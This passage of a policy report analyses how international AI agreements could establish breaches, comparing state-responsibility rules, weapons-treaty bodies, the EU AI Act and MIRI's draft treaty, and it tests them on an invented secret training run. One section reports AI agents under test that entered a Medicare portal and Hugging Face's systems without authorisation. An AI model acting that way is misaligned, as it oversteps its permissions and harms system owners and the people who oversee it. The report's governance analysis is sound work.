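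Even passing the necessary laws, the easy part, was slow. In 2003 so many parties still lacked them that the OPCW's Conference adopted an action plan with a deadline of November 2005. Many missed the deadline, and the Conference continued to offer help instead of declaring them in breach.

### Requiring reasonable care

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches by those under its jurisdiction. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained this duty in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion on mining the international seabed. A company can mine there only if a state sponsors it. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, wanted to sponsor a company but feared being unable to pay for a serious accident.

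ITLOS (2011) held that a state sponsoring a company must use appropriate means to make it comply. As ASIL put it, the duty does not require "the contractor's compliance in every case", though riskier activities may call for stricter care. The state has to pass laws and supervise the company, and a contract between the two is not enough. The judges also listed duties that fall on the state itself, such as giving people a way to claim compensation.

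The International Court of Justice applied the same idea in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. States must have laws, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement, and must monitor private operators as well as public ones. The more likely and serious the harm, the more the Court expects of them. States must also actively seek the scientific information they need to judge the risk, so a government cannot use its failure to ask as a defence.

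The Court said that a state "does not incur responsibility simply because the desired result is not achieved", but is responsible if it failed to take all the measures within its power. The University of Eastern Finland commentary *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* explains that when private companies pollute, the wrongful act is the government's failure to regulate them, not the emissions themselves. Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) notes that the companies have no duties of their own under the opinion.

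A body applying this standard would therefore have to prove what the state could have done, what it knew at the time, and what it failed to do. It could find a breach before any harm occurred, when there was only a risk. Proving that the failure caused damage matters if the victim wants compensation.

Most of that evidence would be in government files, such as licences, inspection schedules and letters between the regulator and the company. An inspectorate trained to count chips would also need lawyers, auditors and a right to see those files.

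The two opinions differ on how much to expect of poor countries. The Court treats a state's capabilities as a key factor in what due diligence requires. ITLOS held sponsoring states to broadly the same standard whatever their wealth, because companies might otherwise set up in whichever country had the weakest rules. The ITLOS approach is safer for AI, since a developer can rent a data centre abroad far more easily than a manufacturer can move a factory. But neither opinion is binding and both are about the environment, so an AI agreement would have to write the duty into its text.

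| Rule | What the body must prove | The state's likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Default law | The company was using governmental authority, the state instructed or controlled it, or the state adopted its act | The company acted on its own |
| Direct responsibility (Outer Space Treaty) | The company broke the treaty's terms, and its activity was the accused state's "national activity" | The company is another state's concern |
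| Duty to legislate (Chemical Weapons Convention) | The required law is missing, or the authorities do not enforce it | The law exists, and the police did their job |
| Due diligence (seabed and climate opinions) | The state failed to take steps that it could reasonably have taken | It did what it could with what it knew |

### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, while researching public spending on medicine in Australia, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally got into a statistics portal without authorisation. The portal was run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the agent read non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The company discovered the intrusion in August, while reviewing its agents' past behaviour, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

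This was one of many such incidents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Agents run by its competitor Anthropic have also got into other organisations' systems, though Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no cases involving Australian government websites.

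Australia treated the Medicare intrusion as a matter between itself and the company. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether the law was still adequate. A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who said the company's response "was not good enough".

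Officials were less alarmed in private. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and messages released in November. A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September called the incident "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications. The government now plans a law on AI safety for 2027 and is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

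Australia is not known to have made any claim against the United States. It had no AI treaty to invoke, the damage was minor, and the United States is its closest military ally. Its case would also have been weak under the default rules, because OpenAI is not an American government body, it was not exercising public powers, and nothing suggests that any official directed the test or approved of the result.

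The answer would be different if a government department had run the agent. Under Article 7 of the Commission's articles, a state is responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The article was written with officials in mind, and no court is known to have applied it to software. Still, a government that chose to use an agent could hardly argue that the agent's conduct was attributable to no one.

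Suppose instead that both countries had joined a treaty forbidding AI systems to enter other people's computers without permission. If the treaty had a rule like Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, OpenAI's admission would be nearly all the proof needed, and the United States would be in breach however careful it had been. That is a lot to ask of a government when OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs. Strict responsibility is easier to justify for very large training runs, which are few and expensive and which a government can license one at a time.

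If the treaty only required a law, the United States could point out that it already has one, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. But OpenAI says that its models "took actions we did not intend", so a prosecutor might struggle to prove intent. Australia's taskforce faces a similar question about Australian law. A treaty on the chemical model should therefore require an offence that companies can commit through negligence, because otherwise the law will hardly ever apply.

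Whether the United States had exercised due diligence would depend on the timing. The Medicare intrusion happened in June, before the Hugging Face break-in became public, so Washington could argue that it had no particular reason to expect it. That defence would be much weaker for an intrusion in the autumn. Australia could also ask why American rules let a company take four weeks to report an intrusion it had already documented. Under the climate opinion's reasoning, a state that never required such reports could not easily claim that it didn't know.

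Under any of these rules, someone would first have to notice what the company had done. Kwon agreed that Australia might not have discovered the intrusion if OpenAI had not written to it. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An AI agreement could require companies to report incidents to their own government within a fixed time, and require governments to pass the reports to a named authority in the affected country. The chemical treaty's national authorities are a good model. A state that failed to pass on a report would also commit a breach of its own, which a council could easily establish from the date on a letter.

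### Judging the company itself

The European Union's AI Act puts duties directly on the companies that provide general-purpose AI models, so its enforcers do not have to decide whether a state is responsible. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and order a provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

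To fine a provider, the Commission must prove that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission both gathers the evidence and makes the decision, two roles that the weapons treaties are designed to separate. The provider is protected by a right to be heard and a right to appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or change the fine.

The Act might not have covered the Medicare intrusion even if the portal had been in Europe. It exempts research and testing on a model before the provider puts it on the market, and OpenAI's agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. Whether the exemption applied would depend on how closely that model was related to one already on sale. An AI agreement concerned with dangerous development would need to cover models that only the company can use.

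The Commission has this power because 27 governments gave it to a common institution with its own courts, and because foreign companies want to sell in Europe. A worldwide treaty body would have neither advantage at first. But the seabed regime shows that states will sometimes let an international organisation deal with companies directly. Mining companies sign contracts with the International Seabed Authority, which can fine them, or suspend or end their rights, for serious violations. The state that sponsors a company has its own duty to supervise it with due diligence, so the company's breach and the state's failure to supervise are separate cases against different defendants.

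An AI agreement could copy the seabed system by having an international body license the largest training runs, with the developer's government as sponsor. The system was easier to set up for the seabed, because no state owns the international seabed and nobody may mine there without the Seabed Authority's permission. Data centres are on national territory, so the United States and China would each have to let a foreign official fine one of their own companies for something it did at home.

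## What proposed AI agreements provide

As of December 2026, there is no AI equivalent of the International Seabed Authority, and no known agreement gives an international body the power to find a state in breach of a limit on AI development.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature in 2024. Participating governments report to a Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably. The convention does not empower the Conference to declare a breach, and it largely exempts research on AI systems not yet in use. The accord that the White House signed with AI companies in September 2026 is voluntary and binds no state.

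In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which use nearly the same words and set no limits on either side. In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

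The planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other. Until they agree, a government that kept an incident quiet would not be breaking any rule of the channel.

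Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of their content or timing (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). That same week he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Because the understanding on human involvement exists only in interviews, there is no text to judge a breach against. It also covers only military use of AI, not its development.

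Anyone looking for a compliance procedure therefore has to turn to proposals.

### A council of two

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

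Article II of the draft doesn't require proof that a state meant to build superintelligence, since such intent would be close to impossible to prove. If development breaks the training limits and lacks authorisation, everyone must assume that its aim was superintelligence. Carlson suggested a similar but rebuttable presumption for undeclared nuclear material, while the draft doesn't mention rebuttal.

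Other breaches would be easier to establish. Under Article V, a state must declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It must update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A cluster of exactly 16 would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. A state that wanted to reach that total sooner in secret would have to hide a larger cluster, and hiding it would already be a breach.

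The draft's secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, monitors declared training and can order a run to pause if a model shows worrying abilities. It relies mainly on governments' own intelligence for evidence of secret projects. The United States and China each run a separate verification effort, and the secretariat must give them all its information, unfiltered. The two governments also make up the initial Executive Council. They appoint and can recall the Director-General, and they pay the regular budget. Other states could join the Council later, but the draft does not specify how.

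Article XI sets out how to deal with a suspected breach:

1. The worried state notifies the other state, the Director-General and the Council.
2. The other state acknowledges the message within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
3. If that does not settle the matter, the worried state can ask the Council to take it up, or request an inspection.
4. The Council determines whether there was a violation.
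5. If there was, the Council can require more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include force.

This gives the Council clearer authority to declare a breach than the chemical treaty gives its own council. But "all proactive" decisions need consensus. The draft does not define "proactive", though with two members it is hard to see how one could make a finding without the other. The articles on the Council and on disputes do not take away an accused member's vote, so the United States and China could each block any finding against itself.

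Taking away the accused state's vote would not help, because if China accused the United States, China would be the only judge left. A council of two can reach a finding against any country except its own members, the two most able to break the agreement. Adding members while keeping the consensus rule would make findings even harder to reach, because each new member could block findings against itself and its allies.

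Inspections have the same problem. Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections "a critical function" and say they modelled them on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues' draft instead requires every Council member to approve, so the United States would need China's agreement to inspect a Chinese data centre. Once the Council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials from another party may search vehicles leaving it until then. The inspected state can still reject individual inspectors, as Iran did with the IAEA's, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

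### Force without a finding

Article XII lets any party take Protective Actions, without waiting for the Council, if there is "credible evidence" that anyone is developing superintelligence in violation of the draft's rules, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, they should be a last resort after steps such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

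The article requires the attacking state to publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and forbids it to seize territory or change the regime. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements. The Council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. But if the United States carried out the strike, the Council could not condemn it without an American vote. If the two members disagreed, the target would have to decide for itself whether its promise not to retaliate still applied.

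Scher and colleagues defend being this explicit because, they argue, deterrence is central to the agreement and works better when everyone knows the consequences. They also set short deadlines in the hope that governments will wait for a ruling, while realistically admitting that no agreement can stop a state from acting when it thinks its security requires it. But the draft makes it easier to justify a strike than to obtain a finding of breach, although the finding is what would persuade other governments that the strike was fair. One precedent they cite, Israel's bombing of Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025, is discouraging because it halted the IAEA's verification work.

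### Fifteen seats and an undefined majority

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, was published with a draft treaty that shares much of its wording with the MIRI agreement but sets up a different council. Article III creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all parties, a technical secretariat and a 15-member Executive Council. Five seats are reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten are filled by election for two-year terms.

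This treaty uses the Security Council's membership formula but has no veto. Each member has one vote, and ordinary decisions need a majority. Eleven votes were not enough to save the UN's panel on Iran, but they would have been enough under this treaty.

The outcome of closer votes would be unclear, because Article III does not define "majority" for most purposes, including the approval of inspections. If 7 members voted for an inspection, 3 voted against and 5 abstained, the inspection would have a majority of members present and voting, but would fall one vote short of a majority of all members. The phrase "present and voting" appears once, in a clause about accepting changes. Its absence elsewhere could be read to mean that "majority" has a different meaning there, or that the drafters simply assumed the usual one. The IAEA and the OPCW chose opposite rules on abstentions, so there is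 no usual meaning that would settle the question.

It is also unclear who declares a breach. The Conference is to "consider compliance matters reported by the Executive Council", which could mean that the Council finds a breach and the Conference chooses the response, or that the Conference does both. Article III gives each party one vote in the Conference and sets the quorum at half the parties plus one, but states no threshold for the Conference's decisions. It does not bar an accused state from voting in either body.

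These gaps are easier to fix than the two-member deadlock. Drafters could define "majority" and add a rule on the accused state's vote in a few lines. It is harder to know whether Washington or Beijing would join a body that could outvote them. Scher and colleagues evidently doubt it, since they say power over the agreement should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities".

Both drafts let the Director-General change the training limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Neither draft's Article III covers a run that was lawful when it started but exceeded a limit introduced while it was under way, or a run that broke a new limit that later lapsed. A state accused in either case would have a good defence, and drafters should decide in advance whether to accept that defence.

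### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country's regulation of AI meets international standards. It would not certify companies or individual AI projects. The organization would be modeled on bodies including ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, which judges countries' controls on money laundering.

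Under this scheme, refusing to certify a state is the equivalent of finding a breach. Other states would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from the uncertified country, and could stop selling it specialised chips. Governments would apply these measures through their own laws, so no council would have to vote for sanctions. The organisation would also avoid most disputes about whether a company's conduct counts as the state's, because it assesses the state's own laws and regulators.

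Certifying that a state has good rules does not show that nobody is breaking them. A state could pass an assessment of its regulators while a secret military project trained a forbidden model. The trade penalty is also strongest against small exporters, because few governments could afford to stop buying American or Chinese goods, and those that tried would face retaliation. Certification would work better for regulating ordinary commercial AI than for enforcing a ban that a single hidden project could defeat.

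| | Scher and colleagues | *If Anyone Builds It*, Article III | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds facts | Governments' own intelligence and inspectors, with a secretariat that monitors declared training | Technical secretariat | The new organisation, by assessing national regulation |
| Who declares a breach | Executive Council | **Gap:** Council or Conference | The organisation, by refusing certification |
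| By what vote | Consensus, at first of the United States and China | **Gap:** "majority" of the Council, undefined; no threshold for the Conference | No treaty text |
| Whether the accused votes | No rule against it, so a Council member can block | No rule against it | No treaty text |
| Review | Council reviews uses of force; no court in the article on disputes | None | No treaty text |
| What happens next | More monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, force | Conference considers the matter | Import bans and chip controls |

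### Objections and replies

Much of the published argument about the MIRI draft concerns whether a halt would work at all. Some of it bears directly on compliance.

One objection is that countries outside the agreement could build superintelligence while its members held back. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group that wrote the draft, answers that outsiders would lack the chips. American companies design most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all the processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could cut off supply, and outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. Members would also bar their citizens from helping forbidden research abroad. The team concedes that better algorithms could eventually cancel this advantage, though it thinks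 that would take a state with few chips many years.

The reply about chips is strong, but it leaves a legal problem. A state that never joined the agreement cannot breach it, just as North Korea's tests did not breach the test-ban treaty. The draft nevertheless authorises force against non-parties and justifies it as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. The members can promise not to punish one another for a strike, but their agreement cannot remove a non-party's rights.

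The historical examples that Scher and colleagues give don't settle the matter either. They cite the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as ways of handling such states, yet North Korea got its weapons. In the commentary on their draft, they note that four countries acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and say that a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. By that standard, an agreement enforced only as well as the NPT would fail.

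The MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposed agreement is firmer about withdrawal, the route North Korea took. A departing member would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and could still face Protective Actions afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. A government that had decided to leave seems unlikely to cooperate for a year, but its refusal would at least be visible.

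Another objection is that leaving the chips in place makes it too easy to break out. A state could expel the inspectors and start training on clusters it already owns. Ten thousand H100s running at half their full speed would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about two and a third days, less than half the time the draft allows an accused state to explain itself. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories might delay a breakout by a decade or more, but they kept them so that people could go on using existing AI. They say they are "optimistic" that verification and political will would be enough. They also left some margin by setting the limit below the level at which they expect a model to be dangerous, and a run a hundred times larger would take the same chips about 230 days. Better algorithms will erode that margin if the research ban fails. On the trend they cite,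 the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, so after two years a run at the limit would match one nine times its size today.

Critics also fear that a regime that tracks chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The authors reply that a race is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, and that narrow powers and multilateral control would limit abuse. They may be right that a race is worse, but their draft is weak on multilateral control. Any supervised training run in any member country needs written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. A French university could lose its project if either refused, and France would have no vote on the Council that oversees the system.

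## Testing the designs on a suspected AI breach

In this invented case, a treaty forbids any training run above 10²⁶ calculations and holds each state responsible for runs on its territory, including those by private companies. On 1 April the treaty's secretariat concludes that a company has probably broken the limit at an undeclared data centre in one of the two leading AI powers.

Shipping records and satellite images of waste heat suggest that 50,000 chips have been running at full load there for 60 days. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, together they have done about 1.3 × 10²⁶, plus or minus 25%. The lowest estimate is just under the limit. The company says that the chips serve customers, and the host government says it knew nothing about the site. The accuser, which is the other leading AI power, wants action. If the company is training a model, it will finish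 on 11 May, 40 days after the secretariat's conclusion, but nobody outside the company knows that.

### Five procedures for the same evidence

In the table, day 0 is 1 April. The dates assume that each body takes all the time its real rules allow or, where they set no deadline, as long as the real body took.

| Design | Real model | Inspectors reach the border | Decision on the breach | Where the host or its allies can stop it |
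|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to states only | Test-ban treaty | Day 6 | None required | Vote on the inspection |
| Cooperative committee | Montreal Protocol | Only if the host invites them | About day 223 | Its reply, then the invitation |
| Board vote on the inspectors' report | IAEA | No fixed date | Day 12, or about day 69 at a regular meeting | Vote on the finding, then the referral |
| Secretariat names the violator | OPCW | Day 1 or 2 | Name on day 0; council's first demand about day 90 | Entry to the site, then the council's vote |
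| Tribunal of individuals | Kyoto enforcement branch | No inspectors of its own | About day 110 | Jurisdiction, then access to records |

If the secretariat may only distribute data, it has to send out its figures without the conclusion. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), the accuser could request an inspection the same day, the council would vote by day 4, and inspectors would send a progress report by day 29. The inspectors could be at the site with about a month of the training run left. But the council has to approve the inspection, so the host's allies can block it, and even after an inspection the council need not announce a finding.

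The cooperative committee is by far the slowest. UNEP's *Annex II* (1998), which sets out the ozone procedure, gives the host three months to reply to the secretariat, or longer if circumstances require. The committee usually meets twice a year, so it could take up the case in July, and the parties would decide in November, six months after the run ended. The committee's report has to be ready six weeks before the parties meet, so if the first letter went out in August, a strict reading would push the decision to November of the next year, about 15 months later.

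The speed of the board design depends on whether a member asks for a special meeting. According to the IAEA's *Board of Governors*, its Board generally meets in March, June, twice in September, and November, so a report dated 1 April would wait until June, about four weeks too late. But any Board member can ask for an earlier meeting. In June 2025, members backing Iran asked for one on a Friday and the Board scheduled it for the Monday, according to Deccan Herald's *UN nuclear watchdog's board to meet over Israel's Iran strikes, diplomats say* (2025). A board could therefore meet on day 3, though the host would have little time to answer. A finding on day 12 would match the gap between the Director General's report on Iran and the Board's finding. After a finding, a host with a veto could block any response from the UN Security Council.

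When the secretariat can name the violator, the host cannot stop the conclusion from coming out. Inspectors can also move quickly. The International Peace Institute (2017) notes that the OPCW can send a team to investigate alleged use in under 24 hours because it has its own staff and money. For a challenge inspection, the host may get as little as 12 hours' notice, and the Chemical Weapons Convention does not let the council's deliberations delay the team. Penalties are much slower. At the pace of the Syrian case, the host would lose its vote after about a year. Counting from day 0 also makes this design look faster than it would be, since the OPCW's identification team worked for ten months before its first report.

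A host that resents being named could retaliate against the head of the secretariat. Under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, appointing or recalling the Director-General takes two-thirds of a 15-member council, or 10 votes. A host with five allies would have six votes, which could block a second term but not dismiss the Director-General.

The tribunal's date comes from Greece's case under the Kyoto Protocol. A panel of individuals can question the company's engineers and must give reasons, but only if the host has accepted its authority. The host could also withhold the computer logs, so the treaty would need a rule letting judges draw inferences from a refusal.

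### The same case on 2, 15 and 35 seats

The table shows how many votes each rule would require if councils of different sizes used it. The thresholds count all members.

| Decision | 2 seats | 15 seats | 35 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an inspection (test-ban ratio, 30 of 51) | 2 | 9 | 21 |
| Find a breach by a simple majority | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Find a breach or impose penalties by two-thirds | 2 | 10 | 24 |
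| Stop a challenge inspection by three-quarters | 2 | 12 | 27 |

On a two-seat council, every voting rule requires unanimity, because a majority of two is two. If the accuser and the host hold the seats, the host can block a finding by voting against it. Counting only yes and no votes doesn't help, because a tie defeats a proposal under the IAEA's rules. If the accuser later broke the treaty, it could block a finding in the same way.

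Adding a third seat, even one that rotates among smaller states, works better than taking away the host's vote, which would leave the accuser as the only judge. With three seats, a finding would need two votes, so the accuser would have to persuade a government outside the dispute.

If both disputants are excluded from voting on a two-seat council, nobody is left to vote. Under the test-ban rule, an inspection would not happen because it could not get the yes votes it needs. Under the chemical treaty's rule, the inspection would go ahead because nobody could vote to stop it. The outcome when nobody votes therefore matters more than the size of the majority.

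On a larger council, the host cannot block a decision alone, but it may be able to with its allies. Suppose the host and its allies hold 5 of 15 seats. The other ten members can reach two-thirds only if they all vote yes. If the host's group holds 12 of 35 seats, the other 23 fall one vote short. Under a simple majority rule, the other members would have enough votes in both cases, unless the 12 walked out to break the quorum.

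### How the designs compare

Only the board and the naming secretariat are likely to reach a conclusion before 11 May, and neither can switch off the chips. The date matters because the breach produces a finished model, which the company can copy. Scher and colleagues say that if a model is dangerous to use, governments must control its use as well as further training, but their agreement focuses on training. A late finding would therefore require different powers from an early one.

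Treaty deadlines were written for slower technologies. The chemical treaty gives a state 10 days to answer a question about its compliance, and an unsatisfied accuser can request a special session of the Conference after 60 days. The invented run would have ended almost three weeks earlier. Scher and colleagues chose five days for replies and say that even this may be too long. The same 50,000 chips would pass their limit of 10²⁴ after about 11 hours, before any council could act, so enforcing a low limit depends on finding the chips before training starts.

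The secretariat that publishes its own conclusion is the hardest design for a leading AI power to obstruct, because publishing requires neither a vote nor access to the site. After that step, every design needs access, and most of the useful evidence is inside the site. The tribunal would resist pressure well once a case was under way, because its members do not take instructions from governments. It is vulnerable earlier, when states choose the judges and decide whether to accept their authority.

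The designs differ in how well they protect secrets. The cooperative committee is safest, because it relies mainly on what the host chooses to supply. Distributing raw data works well for earthquakes, but here it would give the accuser's government detailed records from a company that competes with companies in its own country. A tribunal would also have to show the accuser whatever the company filed in its defence, unless the judges could hear part of the case in private. The board can keep details among its members, though IAEA reports on Iran have regularly leaked. Naming the company would require revealing only the site, the dates and the estimated total.

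Suppose the company was telling the truth and the chips did serve customers. Under the data-only design, nobody would have declared a breach, but nobody could clear the company either. The committee would handle a false suspicion well, because the host could submit corrected figures, as Zambia did over its refrigerants, and the committee could drop the matter. A board that had already found a breach would need another vote to withdraw the finding, and its members might delay that vote for political reasons. The secretariat would have to admit its error after customers and investors had reacted. The tribunal offers the best formal correction, but inspectors could clear the company much sooner by checking what the chips were doing. An innocent host therefore has good reason to let inspectors in quickly, and a refusal would reasonably count against it.

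None of the designs automatically applies to a private firm. Under Article IV of Scher and colleagues' draft, a state may not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limit. A state that discovers a run over the limit must report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the secretariat's approval. This duty would help in the invented case, because the host says it did not know about the run. It cannot claim this after 1 April. If it then does nothing, the council can find it in breach of the duty to halt the run, using the date of the secretariat's letter and evidence that the chips kept running. The finding would still need proof that the chips were training a model.

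Publicity puts more direct pressure on the company, because its bank, insurer and chip supplier may respond to a published conclusion before any government does. Naming is therefore the most effective design against a firm, but it also does the most harm if the firm is innocent.

### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

People who call for an international AI regulator often have the IAEA in mind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited it as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed a similar agency.

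Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that AI and nuclear technology are very different and that the nuclear model "would not work at all well for AI". Stewart (2023) accepts in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that safeguards give confidence that nuclear material is not going into weapons, but he also thinks the model fits AI poorly.

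The invented case supports their objection on evidence. Inspectors who reach an enrichment plant months late can still look for traces of uranium, but at a data centre they might find the same 50,000 chips serving customers, with the logs deleted and the model stored elsewhere. However, the objection concerns how inspectors establish facts and does not settle whether a board, a secretariat or a tribunal should judge those facts. The IAEA's experience of voting on a breach is still useful to a body that inspects something other than uranium.

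Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, say that comparing AI governance to nuclear non-proliferation inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. That is a fair warning against one agency for every use of AI, since a limit on training runs would do nothing about a biased hiring tool. It is a weaker objection to a treaty with one narrow limit, but their point about expectations still applies. A board could find a breach on day 12 and the chips could keep running for another 28 days, which most people would not expect under a nuclear-style watchdog.

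Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, uses the cases of Iran, Syria and Russia to argue that international bodies provide valuable verification but depend on powerful states to act on the findings. He also notes that governments founded the IAEA after the atomic bombings had made the danger plain, whereas experts still disagree about when and how advanced AI might threaten global security. He doesn't expect an agreement to last forever, but it would have to last long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years. By that standard, a board could be worth having even if a leading power defied it once, as long as the agreement survived.

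The policy researcher Miles Brundage likes the idea of an IAEA for AI and thinks the comparison between nuclear material and computing power is better than many people believe. Yet in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he admits that "bombs are still falling" even though almost nobody doubted the agency's main conclusions about Iran. Trusted inspectors can settle a factual dispute and still have little influence over what governments do next.

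*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's verification tools separately for use on AI, whereas much of this debate treats the agency as something to accept or reject whole. Drafters can also assess decision procedures one by one.

### Mixing the designs

One combination is to publish the secretariat's conclusion automatically but require a high vote for sanctions. In the invented case, the host would have five days to reply, and the secretariat would publish its conclusion and the reply together on day 5. Sanctions would need two-thirds of all members, which makes sense because they work only if many states apply them. The host's allies could then block sanctions but could not hide the reason for proposing them, and other governments could still act individually. The danger is that the secretariat could conclude only that the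 host had "probably" exceeded the limit. If it knew that every conclusion would become public, it might wait for near-certainty while the run continued. If it published too early and was wrong, the host would have a good excuse to restrict inspectors. Publishing the range of estimates, including the one below the limit, would reduce both problems but not remove them.

Another combination makes inspections automatic through the chemical treaty's reverse vote, then leaves a board to decide, by a majority of all members, whether there has been a breach. The host's allies would find it very hard to stop inspectors from gathering evidence, and an innocent company could clear itself within days. But a rival could abuse the rule. Even with Scher and colleagues' limit of 20 challenge inspections a year, an accuser could enter its main competitor's best data centres every 18 days. Drafters could require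 some physical evidence for each request, such as power use that did not match a site's declared purpose. The secretariat would check only that the evidence existed.

The two combinations above might establish a breach quickly but would not stop the run. For that, a treaty could let the secretariat order the chips to stop for 14 days, unless the council lifted the order. This extends the Director-General's temporary power over training limits in Scher and colleagues' draft. An order on day 1 would come with more than a third of the training left. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, the 50,000 chips would cost some $1.6 billion. If they last four years, two idle weeks would waste about $15 million of hardware. That is a small price for stopping a dangerous run, but the losses could be much higher if hospitals or banks were using the site. The host might also ignore the order,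 and the secretariat could not enforce it. An order to preserve the logs would be easier to obey and harder to justify refusing, but it would let the training continue.

A board could also decide first, with its finding in force while a tribunal reviews it. The host could not gain time by appealing, as governments now do at the World Trade Organization, and the prospect of review would encourage board members to give proper reasons. But if the board acted on day 12 and the tribunal took as long as it did over Greece, the company would wait until about day 122 for a ruling, and a company that had done nothing wrong could lose its customers by then. To limit the harm, drafters could allow the board to take only reversible measures until the tribunal rules, such as stopping deliveries of new chips while the existing ones keep running under inspection.
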